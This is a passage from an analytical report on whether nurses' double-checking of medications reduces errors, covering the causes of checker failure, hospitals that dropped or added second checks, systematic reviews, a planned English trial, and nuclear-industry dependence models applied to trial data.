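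The interviews were mainly about incident reporting, so double-checking was a side topic. But the finding about near misses suggests an obstacle to Cymek's remedy of individual feedback. If a second nurse catches a wrong dose and the two just correct it, nobody records how well either of them checked. The hospital then has little to base feedback on and can't learn how many errors the second check catches.

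### Relying on the other person

A second check can be weaker than it looks because a checker relies on the other person, defers to a senior colleague, acts out of habit, or expects to find no error. These four mechanisms often occur together, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

The best-supported explanation is that people rely on the other person. In the control-room experiments, believing they had a partner made people check less, even though their work was otherwise the same. In the 2022 experiments, second checkers relaxed when they could see a reliable partner's verdicts, but not when those verdicts were hidden. Armitage's interviewees and a minority of the Swiss nurses describe something similar. Cymek adds that researchers have reported social loafing in people who work with robots.

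Westbrook describes social loafing as a subconscious reduction in effort, but the evidence that it is subconscious is mixed. In the 2016 control-room experiment, people with a partner checked less than people working alone but did not report lower motivation. In Cymek's experiment with visible marks, second checkers agreed less strongly than first checkers that they had worked as hard as they would have alone. Their average score was 5.2, against 6.1, on a scale from 1 to 7, a difference that would arise by chance about 5% of the time. Some of them seem to have known that they were relying on their partner. If so, reminding people that loafing exists may do less good than making each person answerable for their own check, as the expectation of feedback did.

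Sharing responsibility does not always reduce effort. Half of the Swiss nurses thought that a double check shares responsibility, but two-thirds said they were especially vigilant when a drug required one, because they assumed the drug was dangerous. Requiring a double check for only a few drugs may therefore make the first nurse more careful. A hospital that required one for nearly every drug would lose this effect, because the requirement would no longer signal danger.

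### Deferring to a senior colleague

Unlike the other mechanisms, deference can cause a failure even after a careful check. A junior nurse may notice that a dose looks wrong and say nothing, or decide that a more experienced colleague must have a reason for it. Individual feedback on how thoroughly the nurse checked would not solve this.

The evidence for deference comes mainly from what people say. Armitage's interviewees mentioned it, as did the junior nurses in New Zealand. Observers saw it happen in Douglass's simulation, but the trial did not assign nurses to senior or junior partners to measure the effect. In the Swiss survey, 90% said they could give critical feedback to a colleague who was inattentive during a double check. That is some evidence against widespread deference, but saying so in a questionnaire is easier than challenging a senior nurse in front of a patient.

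Bertović's inspectors did not check less carefully when they heard that their colleague was highly experienced, but this is weak evidence about deference on a ward, because they had no working relationship to protect and the colleague's mistakes were obvious.

### Checking out of habit

*Involuntary automaticity* (Toft and Gooderham, 2009) sets out Toft and Mascie-Taylor's (2005) argument that habit can make checkers less attentive. People who practise a skill such as driving learn to do much of it without conscious attention, which frees them to think about something else. Toft and Mascie-Taylor argue that the same can happen to staff who constantly read checks aloud to each other, especially under stress, time pressure and heavy workloads. They call this "involuntary automaticity" because the checkers don't realise it is happening. Both people may say every item on the list and sincerely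 believe they are concentrating, while paying too little attention to notice an error.

If this theory is right, hospitals cannot find the problem by asking staff. Almost all the Swiss nurses said they noticed when they were inattentive, but nurses who were inattentive without realizing it would say the same. The theory could therefore explain why so many nurses were confident in their own checks while more than a quarter called double-checking a superficial routine.

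Involuntary automaticity is also hard to test, and the support for it comes more from arguments about accidents than from measurements. Toft and Gooderham discuss Lisa Norris, a 15-year-old who received 19 consecutive radiotherapy overdoses in Glasgow in 2006. They point out that working conditions at the centre resembled those thought to cause involuntary automaticity. But the official investigation did not examine psychological causes, and such conditions could also have led to mistakes in other ways. For example, staff who are short of time may deliberately skip part of a check.

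Faster checking doesn't prove that people are checking automatically, either. In Cymek's experiment with hidden marks, the average time per image fell from 8.8 seconds in the first quarter to 6.9 in the last, but the number of targets people found did not clearly fall, so they may have become better at the task. The time per image fell by about the same amount for people working alone and for both members of a pair, so having a partner doesn't explain the change. Habit can weaken a single check just as easily as a double one, and adding a second person with the same habit may not help much.

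### Expecting to find no error

People are more likely to miss things that they rarely find. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Cymek gives the example of breast screening, where only 3 to 5 in every 1,000 cases are cancer. Airports try to counter the effect by inserting fake threats into the X-ray images of luggage, so that screeners find something more often.

A second check can make the effect worse for the person who does it, though it doesn't cause the effect. Suppose that 5 doses in 100 are wrong and the first nurse catches and corrects 4 of them. The second nurse then sees 99 correct doses for every wrong one. The better the first nurse is at catching errors, the fewer the second nurse finds, and the more reasonable it seems to assume that the next dose is correct. This can happen even if the second nurse works entirely independently and isn't trying to save effort.

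When Cymek's second checkers could see their partner's marks, they uncovered about as much of each image as people working alone (87% compared with 89%) but raised far fewer false alarms. They seem to have kept looking but become less willing to call something a target when their partner had not marked it. That is closer to a change in expectation than to laziness. The change would have been sensible for the first three-quarters of the session, when the partner had missed nothing.

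A similar expectation can end a check too early. Patient Safety Solutions reports that ISMP adds "satisficing" to Armitage's list, which means stopping once the first information seen appears correct. A nurse who finds the right drug name on a vial may not read the strength. Priming encourages this, because a colleague has already supplied an answer that seems to fit.

### Do first checkers relax?

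The claim that first checkers are less careful because someone will check after them is common, but researchers have tested it directly only a few times. The control-room studies of 2016 and 2018 do not test it, since both partners worked at once. These are the experiments with a separate first checker that Cymek reports or summarises:

| Experiment | First checkers compared with people working alone |
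|---|---|
| Bertović (2016), flaws in a copper component | No difference in the share found |
| Cymek and Manzey (2022), verdicts hidden from the second checker | No reduction in effort |
| Cymek and Manzey (2022), verdicts visible to the second checker | No reduction in effort |
| Cymek (2024), marks hidden from the second checker | Found 50% of targets, compared with 40% |
| Cymek (2024), marks visible to the second checker | Found 48% of targets across the whole session, compared with 39% |

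None of the five found that first checkers relaxed. Small experiments can miss a modest drop, and Cymek planned hers to detect only large differences between groups. But in both of her experiments, first checkers found more targets than people working alone, about a quarter more when the results are combined. By a rough calculation, a gap this large would arise by chance only 1% or 2% of the time. In the experiment with visible marks, first checkers also spent longer on each image, though that difference was not quite statistically significant. They may have been trying harder because a partner would see their work. They also raised more false alarms there, so part of their lead could come from being more willing to mark anything that looked like a target.

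Being watched by a partner cannot explain everything. When the marks were hidden, participants knew their partner would not see their work and only the pair's joint performance would count. The control-room participants in 2016 were told much the same about how they would be evaluated, but they did relax. The order of the work may matter, because someone who goes first has to produce a complete result before the other person can begin, whereas two people watching the same screen can each hope the other will deal with the next item.

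The main evidence that first checkers do relax is therefore the 10% drop among nurses in the 2026 simulation trial. The trial deserves considerable weight because it involved professionals doing their own job and compared the same nurses under both methods. Westbrook writes that multiple studies have shown social loafing among professional groups from aviation to rescue workers. The two aviation experiments that Cymek describes support this only weakly. In both, crews of two detected no more autopilot failures than one person did, and the researchers suspected social loafing but did not measure effort.

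The hospital interviews and the Swiss survey add only impressions. Zhao and colleagues list diffused responsibility among the reasons why double checks fail, but this too comes from qualitative research. When nurses say that people rely on the second check, they may mean that first checkers relax, that second checkers trust what a colleague tells them, or that colleagues are in a hurry. Requiring the second check to be independent would help only with second checkers' trust in what they are told.

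The nursing trial and the laboratory experiments can both be right. The laboratory partners were strangers with no special skill at the task, and neither had reason to think the other would catch everything. A nurse who hands a syringe to a trained colleague does have reason to think so, and the drop was largest among less experienced nurses, who may have trusted their partner most. But the drop may also have had causes other than reduced effort, such as feeling hurried. It is reasonable to suspect that nurses check less carefully when a colleague will check after them, but this can't be treated as an established rule about people until someone records how long nurses spend on each item and which details they read.

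## What happened when hospitals added or dropped the second check

Research on social loafing helped persuade one hospital to stop requiring a second nurse's check. Helen DeVos Children's Hospital in Michigan had run at least four projects in five years to improve adherence to independent double-checking, but its error rates had not changed appreciably. After another error in its paediatric intensive care unit in 2019, the hospital asked a human factors specialist, who studies how people interact with their tasks and equipment, to lead the investigation. *Leveraging Single-Checks to Improve Medication Safety* (Konwinski, Miller and Steenland, 2021) describes how the team set out to improve the double check and came to doubt that the unit needed it.

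### An intensive care unit that dropped the requirement

When a nurse on the unit scanned a drug that needed a double check, the computer locked until a second nurse signed. Finding that nurse took 7.5 minutes on average, and once took 32. The team removed the requirement for most of the listed drugs but kept it for chemotherapy and intravenous nutrition. The team also left out heart patients, who were in another part of the hospital. Nurses with a question could still ask a colleague for help.

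In the first year of single-checking, the recorded error rate for the listed drugs fell from 1.21% to 0.78%. The team's longer analysis, summarised in Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Checks Don't Do It Again* (2024), did not confirm this improvement. It covered 37,968 doses of high-risk drugs given to 4,417 children over 40 months, and found no significant difference between single- and double-checking in reported errors, length of stay or deaths. The difference in reported errors was small enough to arise by chance about half the time.

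The time saved is much clearer. A double check took 9.7 minutes on average, compared with 1.94 for a single check. At about 950 doses a month, the difference adds up to roughly four hours of nursing time a day, close to the five hours that Konwinski and colleagues estimated in 2021. But the hospital could have saved some of this time without dropping the second check, by unlocking the computer and having nurses click through fewer pages.

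Factors other than the policy change may also have affected the rate. The nurses attended sessions on why double checks fail, which may have made them more careful when checking alone. The first year of single-checking overlapped with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the unit may have had an unusual mix of patients. And because the team acted after an error, the period before the change may have been unusually bad, in which case the rate would probably have fallen anyway.

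### A cancer centre in Singapore

From 2005, two nurses at the National Cancer Centre Singapore double-checked chemotherapy with a checklist. Auditors described the checks as a ritual chant. The centre then required independent checks, but nurses ticked the boxes without looking at the drugs in detail, and incident reports showed that the mistakes came from senior, experienced staff. In July 2011, the centre began letting qualified nurses check alone, a change Chua, Lee and colleagues (2019) report on in *Medication Safety*. To qualify, a nurse had to finish six months' probation, pass an assessment on chemotherapy, work independently and have made no medical errors in the previous six months.

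Errors then fell significantly even though the number of patients rose. Chua and colleagues attribute this to greater accountability, which fits Cymek's finding that people check more carefully when they expect individual feedback. But the training and assessment could also have reduced errors. The centre counted errors from incident reports and audits, and nurses may have been less willing to report their mistakes because admitting one could lose them the chance to work alone.

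Three years later, 35 nurses answered a survey about the change.

| Statement | Agreed, of 24 nurses who checked alone | Agreed, of 11 nurses who still double-checked |
|---|---|---|
| I welcome the time saved | 22 | 10 |
| Checking alone makes me more accountable | 21 | 9 |
| Checking alone adds to my stress | 12 | 4 |
| I worry that errors will increase | 10 | 7 |
| An error would more easily go unnoticed | 9 | 4 |

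Most of the nurses liked checking alone, but many of the same nurses still had doubts about its safety.

The centre kept the second check for newer nurses and dropped it for experienced ones. The 2026 simulation trial would suggest the reverse of this natural choice, because only experienced nurses caught more errors with an independent double check. That result is tentative, but hospitals should not assume that experienced nurses need the second check least.

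### Smaller changes in Australia and the United States

Jarman and colleagues (2002) compared seven months of double-checking with seven months of single-checking at a 400-bed Australian hospital. Alsulami and colleagues give the counts as five error reports with double-checking and four with single-checking, while Koyama gives the reverse. Either way, the counts are too small to show which method led to fewer reports. If Alsulami's counts are right, the data are consistent with single-checking having cut the rate of reports by more than 80% or having more than tripled it. The study is more useful on what nurses thought. They preferred single-checking and estimated that it saved about 20 minutes on each medication round.

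Many health services have since adopted single-checking. *Nurses' Attitudes Toward the Single Checking of Medications* (Cross, Bennett and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 299 nurses in a setting that had used it for more than a decade. This shows that a hospital can use single-checking for years, but it doesn't show how many errors its nurses make. Hospitals also tend to change several things at once. The hospital described in *Nurses' attitudes to single checking medications* revised its policy, wrote a manual, trained its nurses for an hour or two, tested their competence and ran a pilot before switching. If errors fall after all these changes, nobody can tell how much of the fall came from dropping the second check.

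Subramanyam and colleagues (2016) studied the opposite change in the American children's radiology service mentioned earlier, where staff caught four errors after a second person began to verify pump settings. According to the abstract in IVTEAM's *Intravenous medication administration error reduction*, the checks did not delay the start of procedures. Koyama reports 1,473 infusions over a year, so the checks caught about one error in every 370. Even if each check had taken the 7.9 minutes that observers in Sydney measured for intravenous medicines, a second person would have spent about 48 hours checking for each error caught. A hospital might reasonably think this worthwhile, because a wrongly programmed pump can deliver many times the intended dose.

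Those four catches are better evidence than a change in the number of reports, because each was a real mistake that a second person found. But they do not show how many mistakes the first person would have noticed alone, or how many the pair missed. Koyama also reports that intercepted errors fell from four a month to one, which is hard to reconcile with a total of four. Even if the fall was real, it could mean that staff made fewer errors or that they caught fewer.

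### Why "no increase" is weak evidence of safety

Most of these hospitals counted only the errors that someone noticed and reported. If staff report 1 error in 50, a hospital with 1,000 errors a year will record about 20. A 10% rise in real errors would add two reports, too few to distinguish from ordinary variation.

The Michigan analysis seems to have had this problem. Its 95% interval for reported errors runs from 0.02% to 0.08%. The abstract doesn't make clear whether this is the rate itself or the difference between the two periods, but either reading implies at most a few dozen reports among nearly 38,000 doses, so the earlier rates of 1.21% and 0.78% were probably not shares of doses. If there were 20 reports, split evenly between two equal periods, the true rate could have more than doubled or fallen by more than half after the change.

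Dropping the second check can also change how many errors people report. If a nurse working alone draws up the wrong dose without realising it, nobody will report the error unless the patient becomes ill. More than a third of the Singapore nurses who checked alone thought an error would more easily go unnoticed. If second nurses had made a third of all reports, the number of reports would fall by a third even if nurses made as many errors as before. The bias can also go in the opposite direction, as it may have done in the Glasgow pharmacy.

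Serious harm is easier to notice but much rarer. Suppose nurses in Michigan single-checked half of the 37,968 doses, and none of those doses led to a catastrophic overdose. The true rate could still be as high as 1 in 6,300 doses, because a rate that high would produce no catastrophes about 5% of the time. At the rate the unit gives doses, that would be one catastrophe roughly every seven months, which no hospital would accept. Deaths and length of stay are even less sensitive measures, since in intensive care they depend mainly on how ill the children are.

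The hospitals in Michigan and Singapore could therefore have become somewhat more dangerous without anyone finding out, though this doesn't mean that single-checking was dangerous at either one.

### What the systematic reviews concluded

Two systematic reviews have looked for better evidence. Alsulami and colleagues searched the literature up to October 2010 and included 16 articles, only three of which they classed as quantitative studies. They concluded that the evidence was insufficient "to either support or refute" double-checking. Koyama and colleagues searched up to October 2018 and found 13 studies, six of which measured only adherence. They rated three of the 13 as good, and two of those three compared errors under double and single checks. None of the 13 measured harm to patients. They also found too little evidence to say whether double-checking reduces errors or harm, or to recommend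 how and when hospitals should use it.

People often misread these verdicts as proof that double-checking doesn't work. Halligan, Baxter and colleagues (2025) write that a systematic review found no reduction in medication-related harm from double-checking. If they mean Koyama's review, it could not have found this, because none of its studies examined whether double-checking reduces harm. The review's own conclusion makes this mistake easy to make, since it refers to a general "absence of effectiveness" in reducing errors and harm.

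Most of the studies that compared errors were too imprecise to distinguish a useful benefit from none, so they cannot show that the effect is close to zero. The reviews also combined very different policies. A primed check of a paracetamol tablet and an independent check of a heparin pump both count as double-checking, so an average result is of little use in judging either. An earlier review, *Strategies to reduce medication errors* (2006), had listed checks by two nurses among the measures supported by some evidence.

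### A few required checks, or none

The main dispute today is between ISMP and Johanna Westbrook, who led the Sydney study and the 2026 trial and was one of Koyama's co-authors. ISMP wants hospitals to require a small number of independent double checks, while Westbrook called in May 2026 for an end to mandatory double-checking.

ISMP and Westbrook both favor using double checks selectively. ISMP does not recommend one for every high-alert medication, and wants hospitals to decide first what they are trying to catch and whether a second person is the best way to catch it. For example, the prescriber, the computer, a nurse practitioner and several pharmacists may already have checked a chemotherapy patient's body surface area, while nobody verifies that the drug is due on that day of the treatment cycle. ISMP would have the second person check the timing instead. Westbrook would keep second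 checks but let nurses decide when they need one. ISMP and Westbrook disagree about whether a hospital should ever make that decision for the nurse.

In a 2019 reply to Koyama, reprinted in PSQH, ISMP defended its position by arguing that all seven studies comparing errors had shown fewer with a double check. This is wrong for at least one of them. In the 12 rural American hospitals, a larger share of errors reached patients with a double check than with a single one, although the numbers were tiny. Jarman's study also counts against the claim if Alsulami and colleagues did not transpose its figures. Most of the other results lean towards double-checking, but several are imprecise or biased in its favour.

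ISMP's reply is stronger on harm. ISMP answered Koyama's point that few administration errors injure anyone by saying that it recommends checks only for the drugs most likely to cause a catastrophe. That is a good reason to choose the drugs carefully, but it isn't evidence that the check works for those drugs.

Few studies have tested a selective policy, and their results give ISMP little support. The Michigan unit required double checks only for selected drugs and had recently shortened the list, yet dropping most of the remaining checks made no measurable difference. The American insulin trial found no clear benefit either. Neither result is precise enough to rule out a benefit.

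*Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian newborn units, appears to be stronger evidence against ISMP's position. Of the 34 units where a second nurse checked the preparation of high-alert drugs only, 24 reported at least five errors a year, compared with 8 of the 30 units where a second nurse checked every drug. But only 9 of the 24 units with no second check reported that many errors, so the survey doesn't show that more checking is always safer. Units may have introduced selective checks because they had already had problems with high-alert drugs, or units where staff think hard about risk may record more errors. The analysis did not adjust for differences between units, such as the number of babies.

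Westbrook argues for change partly because second checks take so much nursing time. The evidence for change is strongest here, but her figures are higher than the Sydney study she cites can support. She writes that one children's hospital gives more than 3,000 doses a day and spends about 300 nursing hours a day on second checks. The study estimated about 1,800 doses and 133 hours. At its rates, 3,000 doses would take only about 220 hours. But 133 hours a day is still a lot of time to spend on checks that are almost never independent.

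Westbrook goes too far in writing that recent large studies have "confirmed the absence of any safety benefit" from double-checking as nurses practise it. The Sydney estimate for required checks was consistent with a 35% reduction in the odds of an error, and the Michigan study counted only reported errors. It is fairer to say that nobody has shown a benefit from routine primed checks large enough to justify doing them. After the Sydney study, she advised pharmacists to keep following recommendations on independent double-checking until there was more research, according to Australian Pharmacist's *Double-checking does not always reduce medication errors*. Pharmacy checks are a different job, so this does not contradict her advice on nursing, but the same caution would suit nursing too.

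Some evidence from Sydney supports leaving the decision to nurses, as errors were less common when nurses chose to do an optional double check. But nurses ask for help when they are unsure, and someone who has made a slip usually isn't. A nurse who misreads 3 units of insulin as 5 has no reason to call anyone, so only a mandatory check can catch the mistake. Discretion should work better for complicated calculations and unusual orders, where the difficulty is obvious.

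### Scanners and pumps

ISMP and Westbrook both consider barcode scanning a safeguard that reduces the need for a second person. Patient Safety Solutions suggests that technology may explain the Michigan result. If computers calculated the doses and scanners compared the drugs with the orders, the second nurse had few errors left to find. A hospital without scanners should therefore be cautious about copying Michigan's policy.

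Scanning also fails to prevent some errors. In a case that Patient Safety Solutions describes, a doctor ordered 100 units of insulin instead of 10. The scanner confirmed that everything matched the order, and the nurse gave the dose. Afterwards, the nurse thought it seemed too high, tested the patient's blood sugar and treated the overdose. At Vanderbilt, a patient died after a nurse mistakenly gave a drug that paralyses the muscles, in an area that had no scanner. Koyama adds that staff often use workarounds that make scanning less effective.

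A second person would not reliably have caught the insulin order either, since nurses in the simulations were poor at spotting unsuitable prescriptions. A colleague's time is better spent checking how a pump is programmed. Scanning a bag confirms which drug it contains, but not necessarily that someone has typed the right rate into the pump. ISMP favours a manual check here, while Westbrook's article does not discuss pump programming. Nurses in White's simulation caught most of the wrongly programmed pumps, and staff in the radiology service caught four during actual care. On present evidence, a hospital should be most reluctant to drop the pump check and could most easily give up routine primed checks of drugs it already scans.

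### The English attempt to find out

A research programme in England, SaSI-MEDs, is preparing the trial that both sides need. It began in July 2024 and runs until June 2029. NHS England had made it a national research priority in 2022 to find out whether double-checking reduces errors. The University of Hertfordshire gives estimates of £412 million to £1.28 billion a year for the cost to the health service of the nurses' time spent double-checking.

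Its current stage is a feasibility study in six clinical services at three hospital trusts, described in *Safe Administration of Medicines Intervention (SAM-I)* (Fylan, Lawton and colleagues, 2026). Each service will make a single check the default and remove the second signature from its electronic system. Newly qualified and temporary nurses can use a "supported single check", in which they prepare and check the medicine themselves but discuss a specific point, such as a difficult calculation, with a colleague. The services will also train staff, put up posters showing the steps, appoint a ward champion and give regular feedback on errors and time saved. The study excludes cancer wards because they have their own checking procedures.

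Research nurses will watch medicines being prepared and given before and after the change, then compare what they saw with each patient's chart. The error count will therefore not depend on staff reporting their own mistakes, which was the main weakness of the Michigan and Singapore studies. The researchers will also measure how long checks take, whether urgent medicines are late, how long patients stay, and which other tasks nurses leave undone for lack of time. The undone tasks matter because the case for single-checking depends on nurses putting the time they save to good use.

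The feasibility study won't show whether single-checking is safe, and Fylan and colleagues don't plan to test the difference statistically. They expect to observe about 180 doses for which the old policy required a double check, or about 30 per service in each period. If 35% of those doses contained an error, as in the English estimate for intravenous medicines, the study could measure that rate only to within about 7 percentage points.

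The later randomised trial is meant to test whether single-checking is "non-inferior", which means no worse than double-checking by more than an agreed margin. The researchers have not yet set that margin, which will be the most important choice in the trial. With an error rate of 35% and a margin of 5 percentage points, they would need about 1,400 doses in each group, and more to allow for errors that cluster by nurse and ward. But a 5-point margin would allow up to one extra error in every 20 doses in return for the time saved. A stricter margin of 2 points would require about six times as many doses. Even a trial of that size would be poor at measuring rare catastrophes, though it would measure errors well.

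It will also compare single-checking as the researchers would like nurses to do it, with training, feedback and fewer interruptions, to double-checking as nurses do it now. Hospital managers need that comparison. But even if single-checking does as well, a properly independent check of a few dangerous drugs could still be useful, and ISMP could reasonably keep recommending one.

The study received ethical approval on 8 June 2026. In August, the trial registry ISRCTN (2026) listed it as not yet recruiting, with a September start date. NIHR ARC Yorkshire and Humber's *SAM-I Feasibility Study* now lists it as under way. Follow-up observations are due eight to ten months after the first ones, so even the feasibility results cannot be ready before mid-2027.

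## How far two checkers fall short of two independent ones

The planned English trial should show hospital managers which policy leaves more errors, but not why a second nurse adds less than simple arithmetic suggests. The 2026 simulation trial gives a way to estimate the shortfall, because the same nurses checked medicines both alone and in independent pairs. The estimate starts from the formula in the first section:

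pair's miss rate = first checker's miss rate × second checker's conditional miss rate

Engineers who study human error in nuclear plants use the same rule. Boring and Gertman (2016), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Training Course*, multiply the chance that an operator leaves a valve in the wrong position by the chance that a checker fails to notice.

Squaring one person's miss rate to estimate how often two checkers will both miss an error assumes that they are equally accurate and that there is no dependence between them. Swain and Guttmann (1980) call this situation "most unusual" in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*.

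### Twice as many misses as expected

The calculations below are this report's own, based on the trial's published detection rates. Nurses working alone missed 33.7% of the planted errors. If two such nurses checked independently, both would miss 11.4% of the errors (0.337 × 0.337). The pairs in the trial missed 22.3%, about twice as many. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, since the published ranges imply that pairs miss roughly 1.4 to 2.8 times as many errors as independent checkers would.

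If the first checker did as well as a nurse working alone, the second checker missed 66% (0.223 / 0.337) of the errors that the first had missed. A nurse working alone missed about 34% of all errors.

The 66% conditional miss rate is only a rough estimate, with a range of about 51% to 85%. It is based on the raw detection rates, which were 17% higher for pairs than for single nurses. The trial's adjusted figure is 11%, which would give a conditional miss rate of 78%, with a range of 59% to 98%. All of these rates are well above the 34% expected if the two nurses' misses were unrelated.

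### If the first checker relaxes

The first checker may catch fewer errors than a nurse working alone. With the 10% drop that Westbrook reports, the first checker's detection rate would fall from 66.3% to 59.7%, leaving 40.3% of errors undetected. If an independent second checker were as careful as a nurse working alone, the two together would miss 0.403 × 0.337, or 13.6%, of errors. The first checker's drop therefore accounts for only about a fifth of the gap between 11.4% and 22.3%.

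It does lower the second checker's estimated miss rate on errors the first checker missed, from 66% to 55% (0.223 / 0.403). That is still far above 34%, so the second checker either checked less carefully or tended to miss the same errors as the first. The detection rates alone aren't enough to tell which. If working in a pair had made each nurse catch a fifth fewer errors, the pair would have missed about 22% even if their misses were unrelated.

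### If one checker influences the other

The trial's procedure kept the two checks separate, but two nurses in the same room can still affect each other. The second may hurry because the first is waiting, or one may notice an error and let the other talk them out of it.

If two nurses with these miss rates checked independently, one would catch an error that the other missed about 45% of the time. To miss 22.3% of errors together, they would have to resolve about a quarter of these disagreements wrongly. That seems too many for errors such as a wrong vial, where a nurse can point to the label. It is more plausible for an unusual dose, since junior nurses in Douglass's simulation failed to correct senior colleagues. Researchers could measure how often nurses resolve disagreements wrongly by having each nurse record a verdict before the two speak.

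High-hazard industries have tried to keep checkers from influencing each other by separating them further. *Check Mate* (Watson and Sides, 2018) quotes a definition of independent verification that requires the second person to work at a different time and place from the first. A ward can seldom arrange this when a patient needs a drug immediately. Even when it can, separating the checkers doesn't make an error that is hard to see any easier to catch.

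### Errors that are hard for everyone

In a hypothetical set of 200 planted errors, half are easy and half are hard. Any nurse misses 5% of the easy ones and 62.4% of the hard ones. One nurse working alone therefore misses about 5 easy errors and 62 hard ones, or 33.7% of the total, which matches the rate in the trial.

A second nurse, who has never met the first, now checks for the 67 errors the first one missed. Nearly all of these errors are hard, so the second nurse misses about 39 of them, or 58%. Together the two miss 19.6% of the original 200 errors, rather than the 11.4% expected if their misses were unrelated. Their misses are related even though they checked separately and neither relaxed or influenced the other.

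The same result holds for any mixture of errors. If two equally good checkers work separately, then

pair's miss rate = m² + V

where m is the average miss rate and V is the variance, a measure of how much the miss rate differs from one error to the next. When all errors are equally hard, V is zero and squaring gives the right answer. In the example, each group's miss rate is 28.7 percentage points from the average, so V is 0.287², or 8.2 percentage points.

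Adding the relaxed first checker to this example brings the pair's miss rate to 21.0%, close to the trial's 22.3%. That leaves only 1.3 percentage points that influence might explain. But the example's split between easy and hard errors is invented, and researchers would need the detection rate for each planted error to find the real one.

White's chemotherapy simulation shows that miss rates can realistically differ a lot between types of error. With the existing checklist, the rates for the four types ranged from 10% for wrongly programmed pumps to 100% for clinically unsuitable orders, and a single nurse missed 49% of the errors overall. Squaring that overall rate suggests that a pair would miss 24%. But squaring the rate for each type separately and then combining the results gives 39%, even if the two nurses never communicate. The figure is higher partly because a second nurse would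 also miss all the unsuitable orders.

In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, by contrast, four types of error were about equally hard to catch, with miss rates from 37% for expired drugs to 45% for documented allergies. If these were the only errors, with equal numbers of each, two people checking separately would both miss 17.5% of them, almost exactly the square of the average miss rate. Individual errors within each type may still have varied in difficulty.

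Shared working conditions can also make two checkers less independent. Lean Blog's *The Independent Double Check and the Risk of Human Error* (2026) describes a second nurse who works the same shift as the first, with the same workload, and concludes that "Correlated failures don't multiply".

If some errors are hard for everyone, improving the check can do more than adding a person. In White's study, two nurses checking separately with the existing checklist would have caught about 28% of wrong-patient errors, while one nurse with the new checklist caught 80%.

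### Pairs that missed more than one nurse alone

The overall result of the 2026 trial combines two groups that performed very differently. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

| | Missed by one nurse alone | Expected for two unrelated checkers | Missed by pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nurses | 33.7% (28.6 to 39.1) | 11.4% | 22.3% (18.1 to 27.1) |
| Experienced nurses | 36.8% (30.6 to 43.5) | 13.5% | 17.5% (13.2 to 23.0) |
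| Nurses with under five years' experience | 27.0% (19.3 to 36.4) | 7.3% | 33.0% (24.6 to 42.7) |

Pairs of experienced nurses missed 17.5% of errors, fairly close to the ideal of 13.5% for two unrelated checkers, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The 66% for all nurses may therefore not describe either group well.

Among nurses with less than five years' experience, pairs missed 33.0% of errors and nurses working alone missed 27.0%. Dividing the first figure by the second implies that the second checker missed 122% of the errors the first one missed, which is impossible. A second checker who only adds catches cannot raise the miss rate, so either the first checker did worse than a nurse working alone, one nurse talked the other out of a catch, or the difference is due to chance.

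The gap of six percentage points could well be due to chance. The ranges overlap widely, and a gap that size would arise by chance about a third of the time. It also almost disappears in the trial's adjusted analysis.

But there is also direct evidence that the first checker did worse, since less experienced nurses missed about 42% of errors in that role. If the second checker had then done as well as a nurse working alone, the pair would have missed about 11%. The pair missed 33%, so the second checker must have missed nearly 80% of the errors that remained. A relaxed first checker can explain why a pair does worse than one nurse only if the second checker also catches few of the remaining errors.

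Watson and Sides, who helped review safety checks for a British nuclear operator, also write that one person sometimes performs better than two because of dependence between the two. They found that two-person checks there had become superficial and routine, and that staff assumed someone else would spot any errors. They do not report miss rates for one person and for two, so their review supports the explanation but does not show how large the effect is.

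### A scale from nuclear power

Engineers often have to estimate dependence without any data on pairs. Swain and Guttmann's method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), has five levels of dependence, from zero to complete. Low dependence moves the second person's miss rate about 5% of the way from its ordinary value to 100%, moderate dependence about 15% of the way, and high dependence 50%. Boring and Gertman teach these formulas in their course and say that THERP is still the basis for most estimates of dependence. *Human reliability assessment of intelligent coal mine hoist system* applies them to mining.

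The table applies the formulas to the trial, with N at 33.7%:

| Level of dependence | Conditional miss rate | Result for the trial | Pair's miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 34% | 11.4% |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 37% | 12.5% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 43% | 14.5% |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 67% | 22.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 33.7% |

The trial's 66% is almost exactly the figure for high dependence. If the first checker relaxed by a tenth, the second checker's 55% is midway between the figures for moderate and high dependence.

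Swain and Guttmann illustrate the levels with someone filling in a tax form. If they add up a column of figures and immediately add it again in the same order, dependence is high. If they misread a badly written 3 as an 8 the first time, they will probably do so again. Adding the column from the bottom up instead lowers the dependence. If they wait a day, the arithmetic is essentially independent, but they are still likely to misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way. On this scale, a second nurse in the trial added about as much as a person who immediately repeats their own sum.

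The close match does not confirm the method, because the levels come from judgement. Swain and Guttmann tried other spacings and rejected those that gave results they found unrealistic. They recommend using real data instead of the model wherever possible. They also designed the levels mainly for tasks that people get wrong 1% of the time or less. The stated purpose of the final version of their *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (Sandia National Laboratories) is to assess errors that affect safety equipment in nuclear plants.

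When each checker misses few errors, dependence makes squaring one checker's miss rate far more misleading. In the trial, high dependence only doubles the pair's miss rate compared with independent checkers. If each person misses 1 error in 100, high dependence raises the pair's miss rate about 50-fold, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 200. In ISMP's pharmacy example, low dependence would raise the share of prescriptions that go out wrong from 1 in 400 to about 1 in 205, and high dependence would raise it to 1 in 38.

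Herberger and Boring, of Idaho National Laboratory, criticise THERP for not covering the range of dependence consistently. Its levels also leave out negative dependence, in which the second person does better on the errors the first one misses. Swain and Guttmann thought this was rare in nuclear plants. Hospitals might be able to encourage it by pairing people with different strengths. In the opioid simulation, doctors were more likely to notice a documented allergy, while nurses and healthcare assistants were more careful about expiry dates. A doctor and a nurse might therefore miss fewer of the same errors than two nurses would, though the simulation didn't test such pairs.

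### How far the result applies elsewhere

Other simulations do not show the same shortfall, although most are too small to rule it out:

| Simulation | Missed by one nurse alone | Expected for two unrelated checkers | Missed by pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alsulami, mixed problems | 36% (27 of 76) | 13% | 12% (5 of 42) |
| Douglass, wrong dose | 91% (20 of 22) | 83% | 67% (14 of 21) |
| Douglass, wrong vial | 46% (6 of 13) | 21% | 0% (0 of 11) |

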